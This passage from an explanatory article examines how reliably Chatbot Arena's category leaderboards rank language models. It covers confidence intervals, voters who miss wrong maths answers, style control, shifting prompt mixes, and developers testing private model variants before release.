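| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 6 (1–10) | 1 (1–7) | 10 (6–10) |
| Amazon Nova | 10 (9–10) | 9 (6–10) | 9 (7–10) | 8 (2–10) |

Avelar Menendez and colleagues call the ordering of two models resolved if the confidence interval for the difference in their strengths excludes zero. They then get each model's range of ranks by counting the models that are reliably better and reliably worse than it, as Arena does for Rank Spread.

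The margin of error on the difference between two models' scores can show which model ranks higher even when their individual intervals overlap. For example, the intervals overlap if two models are 8 points apart and each has a margin of 5. But if their errors are independent, the margin on the difference is only about 7, so the order is resolved, at least before any correction for multiple comparisons.

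Only two of the 100 intervals narrow to a single rank: Grok-4's first place for specificity and Amazon Nova's last place for creativity. An interval from 3 to 8 leaves five of a model's nine comparisons with other models unresolved. By this count, about 36% of comparisons are resolved across all ten tags, compared with 52% for code and 27% each for problem-solving and technical accuracy.

This is partly because there are few usable votes. A battle counts only if both models are among the ten, and the regression has 99 free parameters to estimate. Arena's rankings use millions of votes, so they can resolve far more.

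Adding up several tags can give a clearer result than any single tag. Grok-4 ranked reliably last on complex coding prompts, which have six tags. Its estimated rank for code alone was fifth, so the other tags must have pulled it down. Real coding requests often have several of these tags, so the combined ranking is more useful to a programmer than the code column.

The team also grouped prompts by length instead of by tag, using about 55,000 votes on five older models. For prompts of 89 to 131 tokens, GPT-4-1106 was reliably first and GPT-4-0613 second. For prompts longer than 1,127 tokens, any of the five models could have held any rank.

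### Ranking models when a category is too thin

Some categories will never have enough votes of their own for a stable ranking. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that questions about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up 0.6% of prompts. They estimate that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so an SQL ranking would take 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total. A narrower topic, such as joining SQL tables, would take far more.

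Prompt-to-Leaderboard predicts a ranking from the text of a prompt. It uses a small language model but replaces the final layer, which normally chooses the next word, with one that produces a strength for each of 130 chatbots. For every vote in the training data, the model reads the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two competing chatbots' strengths into a predicted win probability. Training on up to 1.5 million votes adjusts the model to make the actual votes more probable. The method resembles the regression on tags, except that the model learns from the votes which features of a prompt matter.

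To rank models for a set of prompts, such as a company's past queries, Frick and colleagues predict the models' win rates on each prompt and fit one set of strengths to the combined predictions. They tested this on the Chinese and maths categories. With 100 to 250 prompts, the result came about as close to the ranking from actual votes as they could expect given the noise in that ranking. Both categories are large, so they are well represented in the training data. Checking a ranking for SQL joins in the same way would require collecting more votes on prompts about them.

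In January 2025, Frick and colleagues ran a stronger test by entering four versions of the method in the Arena as contestants. Each version sent every prompt to whichever of 34 models it ranked highest for that prompt. All four scored above the best single model, Gemini-exp-1206. The top version reached 1389 against Gemini's 1364, although Frick and colleagues think that its lead over the other three may be due to luck. If the differences between kinds of prompt were only noise, choosing a model for each prompt could not have beaten using the best one every time.

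The method learns a separate output for each model from that model's battles, so a new release can't appear in any predicted ranking until users have voted on it and the team has retrained the program.

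## Whether a category ranking measures the skill in its name

If prompts are tagged accurately and the margins of error are narrow, a maths ranking reliably shows which models' answers Arena's voters preferred on maths prompts. It measures mathematical ability only if voters prefer correct answers, and only for the kinds of problem they submit.

### When voters miss an error

The maths ranking can be checked directly because many maths prompts have one right answer. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, the Yonsei researchers started with 8,035 prompts that Arena had tagged as maths. They used GPT-5.2 to select 2,773 with a definite, verifiable answer. They then had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash judge the competing answers separately, and kept the 2,143 battles on which the two models agreed.

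Both answers were correct in 67% of these battles. In another 23%, only one answer was correct, and users chose it 74% of the time. The other 26% may include some ties. Users' mistakes tended to involve complicated formulas and calculations that need precision, such as discount rates, taxes and square roots. People often ask a chatbot such questions because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice a wrong figure.

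When both answers were correct, users still picked a winner 56% of the time. Those wins made up 38% of all battles, compared with 17% in which a correct answer beat a wrong one. GPT-5.2 also tagged the style of the answers. Half of the winners were concise, 48% went beyond a minimal answer and 39% had a clear structure, such as steps or a table. Some of these votes reward clear explanations, which help students, but explaining well is a different skill from getting the answer right.

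Suppose model A solves 90% of problems and model B solves 75%, and their errors are independent. Only A is right in 22.5% of battles, and only B is right in 7.5%. In the remaining 70%, both are right or both are wrong, so votes based on something other than correctness can distort the ranking.

| How users vote | A's win rate | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Always for the only correct answer, otherwise at random | 57.5% | 53 points |
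| For the only correct answer 74% of the time, otherwise at random | 53.6% | 25 points |
| As in the second row, but B wins 60% of the battles that correctness doesn't separate | 46.6% | −24 points |

In the last row, A ranks below B although it makes less than half as many mistakes.

The 74% figure depends on two language models, which can make the same mistake. If both approve a wrong answer, a user who voted for the right one is counted as wrong. Excluding the 630 battles on which the models disagreed reduces this risk, but it probably also removes many of the problems that are hardest to check, and users may do worse than 74% on those.

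Some prompts have no correct answer. The Yonsei researchers found 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes, such as which side is right in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In 81 battles with a winner, one answer took a side and the other presented several views. The one-sided answer won 54% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 65%, so the votes don't show a preference for either approach. On such questions, a vote may only reflect which answer the voter agrees with. A law and government ranking presumably includes some of these prompts.

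### Style control

Arena's partial remedy is style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced in 2024. It adds the style of the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γz)))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. The full version has four such terms, for length and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the two answers' total. A 20-token difference therefore gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40.

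The regression estimates γ and the models' strengths from the same votes. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, γ is positive, and the regression attributes part of those wins to length instead of the model's strength. The resulting score estimates how a model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting. Length had the largest effect. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts.

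Style control now appears to be the default for text rankings. In August 2025 Arena announced that its search leaderboard would default to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores because style had different effects there, which implies that other leaderboards used style control. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmarks, labels the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 the "default view". Arena publishes the text rankings with and without style control, so readers can see which models' ranks depend on long or heavily formatted answers.

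The adjustment can't help when a voter misses an error, because the formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. Suppose two answers to a tax question have the same length and formatting, and the voter picks the wrong one. Every z is zero, so the vote counts in full for the model that made the mistake.

Style control can also remove too much. Li and colleagues point out that their analysis is observational and that length and quality may be correlated, for example when an answer works through a reasoning problem step by step. In creative writing, style is part of the skill, so an adjusted ranking may leave out part of that skill.

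In 2025 Arena extended the method to emojis and tone, using a language model to grade the tone of each answer from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. The best tone evidently depends on the request, so a single adjustment for all prompts can't fully account for it.

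### Whose prompts the category contains

Arena's visitors aren't a representative sample of people who use a skill at work. About 30% of prompts are about software, which the Yonsei researchers attribute to developers and AI practitioners being overrepresented. Because a prompt can have more than one category tag, their overrepresentation probably affects other categories besides coding.

Work that involves confidential information will hardly appear in Arena's data. Arena's *FAQ* advises users to leave sensitive information out of their conversations, which Arena may share with model developers and publish in research datasets after removing identifying details. Lawyers and doctors therefore have good reason not to submit a client's contract or a patient's notes. Arena's legal and medical rankings are presumably based more on general questions than on case files.

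A category can also be too broad for a reader's task. The Yonsei team asked ten practitioners to use an interface that showed results by topic to choose a model. One thought the broad categories seemed relevant, then found that their subcategories included unrelated material. Another, choosing a model for maths teaching, left out advanced topics because the students would never need them.

Some prompts test hardly anything. More than 1,000 of the 135,634 battles in the Yonsei sample consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there". Users picked a winner in 79% of these, compared with 72.5% of all battles, even though the answers were often nearly the same. Such votes are close to random, and they pull every model's win rate towards 50%.

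Users also repeat stock puzzles. They asked 205 times, with small changes in wording, how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". That is a tiny part of the dataset, but the 400 topic clusters average only about 340 battles each, so one popular puzzle could dominate a narrow ranking. A developer can also train a model on a well-known puzzle without making it better at anything else.

LMSYS began removing repeated prompts in May 2024. It took the most common 0.1%, about 1,000 prompts that were mostly greetings in various languages, and kept at most 25 copies of each. This removed 8.6% of the votes. A stricter filter from July 2025 covers the top 0.5%. It identifies repeats with a hash, a short code computed from the text, so a reworded puzzle probably counts as a new prompt. Both filters only remove repeats, so the rankings still don't cover questions that Arena's visitors never ask.

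Active users also have more influence on the scores, because each vote in a conversation counts. In the spring and summer 2025 data that LMArena (2025) analysed, one conversation contained 118 votes.

### When the mix changes

The coding category includes both beginners' requests for short scripts and questions from the middle of long debugging sessions. The rule for tagging prompts doesn't fix the proportion of each, so if debugging questions become more common, the ranking can change even though the category's name and rule stay the same.

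The votes from ordinary chats that Arena began counting in May 2026 probably had this effect. Arena reported that these battles include earlier conversation and more often involve longer queries, harder prompts, coding and instruction-following. They also contain no ties, because Arena discards a battle if the user skips the vote. Arena planned to add older votes from March to May over the following month, and warned that some scores might shift slightly.

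Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of coding battles that start from a fresh prompt and 45% of those that continue a conversation. If continued conversations rise from 10% to 40% of the category, A's overall win rate falls from 54% to 51%, and its rating lead shrinks from 28 points to 7.

Arena corrects for the two biases in these votes with the same method as style control, adding one term to the formula for each bias. These corrections make the new votes fairer, but they don't restore the old mix of prompts.

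When LMArena included votes from the follow-up rounds that began with the May 2025 redesign, scores fell for o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and every Gemini model, and rose noticeably for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

The new mix may be closer to how people use chatbots, and the extra votes narrow the margins of error. But the new mix also makes a coding ranking from early 2026 hard to compare with one from the autumn. Changes to the classifier can cause the same problem.

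Retired models make this harder to correct. A model that has left the site collects no new votes, so its score reflects the prompts users sent while it was there, while later models face a different mix. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of Arena, argue that such removals can violate the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model and make scores less reliable. They found that 205 of 243 public models had disappeared without notice, while the official list of retired models had 47. Arena gives rare pairings more weight, which corrects for how often models are paired but not for what users asked them.

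### How developers can aim for a high rank

The audit's best-known finding is that, before a release, a developer can privately test several versions of a model in Arena under codenames and release the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in a single month before it released Llama 4. They argue that publishing only the best result inflates scores and favours the few companies that test heavily. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

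Part of the advantage from private testing is luck. If a developer tests 50 equally good versions, random variation in the votes will put some above their true strength, and the developer will pick one of those. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to nothing as new votes come in because the luck doesn't repeat. LMArena also objected that a boost of over 100 points in one of the critics' charts came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of random variation.

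Luck affects category scores more than overall scores because categories have fewer votes. With a tenth of the votes, random errors are about three times as large, so picking the luckiest of 50 versions by category score would gain roughly 35 points, compared with 11 by overall score. That gain would also last longer, because only about one new vote in ten would fall in the category.

Fresh votes do not remove the other part of the advantage, which comes from tuning a model to please Arena's voters. The Llama 4 release is the clearest case. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena acknowledged that Meta had entered a version customised for human preference and should have made this clearer. Arena then added the downloadable version and published more than 2,000 battles for people to inspect. The customised version fell in the ranking when Arena adjusted for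 tone and emojis as well as length and formatting.

LMArena sees it as a good thing when testing helps developers adapt models to the preferences of millions of people. That is reasonable if the ranking is supposed to measure preference. But a developer can rise in a maths ranking by improving a model's explanations alone, so people who read the ranking as evidence of correct answers have more reason for concern.

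Large developers also get more data to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) shared 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's statistics and that the critics' figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding the open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%.

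The critics tested whether the data helps by training a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions taken from Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data can greatly raise a model's win rate with an AI judge on similar prompts, but not how many human votes the same training would win.

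LMArena denied giving anyone preferential treatment. It said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as it had capacity to test. It promised clearer rules, a list of retired models, and a provisional label for scores when more than 10 versions had been tested privately in parallel. The "preliminary" label that Arena introduced in September 2025 is broader and applies to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release.

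Arena's policy of 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows developers to test multiple versions of a model, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its score settles. Critics had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. Neither that policy nor a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets a numerical limit, and Arena still shares conversations from these tests with the developers. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena has a commercial interest here because it sells evaluations to AI companies and others.

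Categories give a developer more chances to advertise a first place. Suppose five models are equally good at everything, so each has a 20% chance of leading any one ranking. Across the 16 text categories other than languages, a given model's chance of leading at least one would be 1 − 0.8^16, or 97%, if the categories were independent. They overlap, so the true figure is lower, but even five independent rankings would give it a 67% chance. This calculation is not evidence that developers choose their announcements this way. A reader who sees a first place advertised can check the model's Rank Spread in that category and its position in the others.
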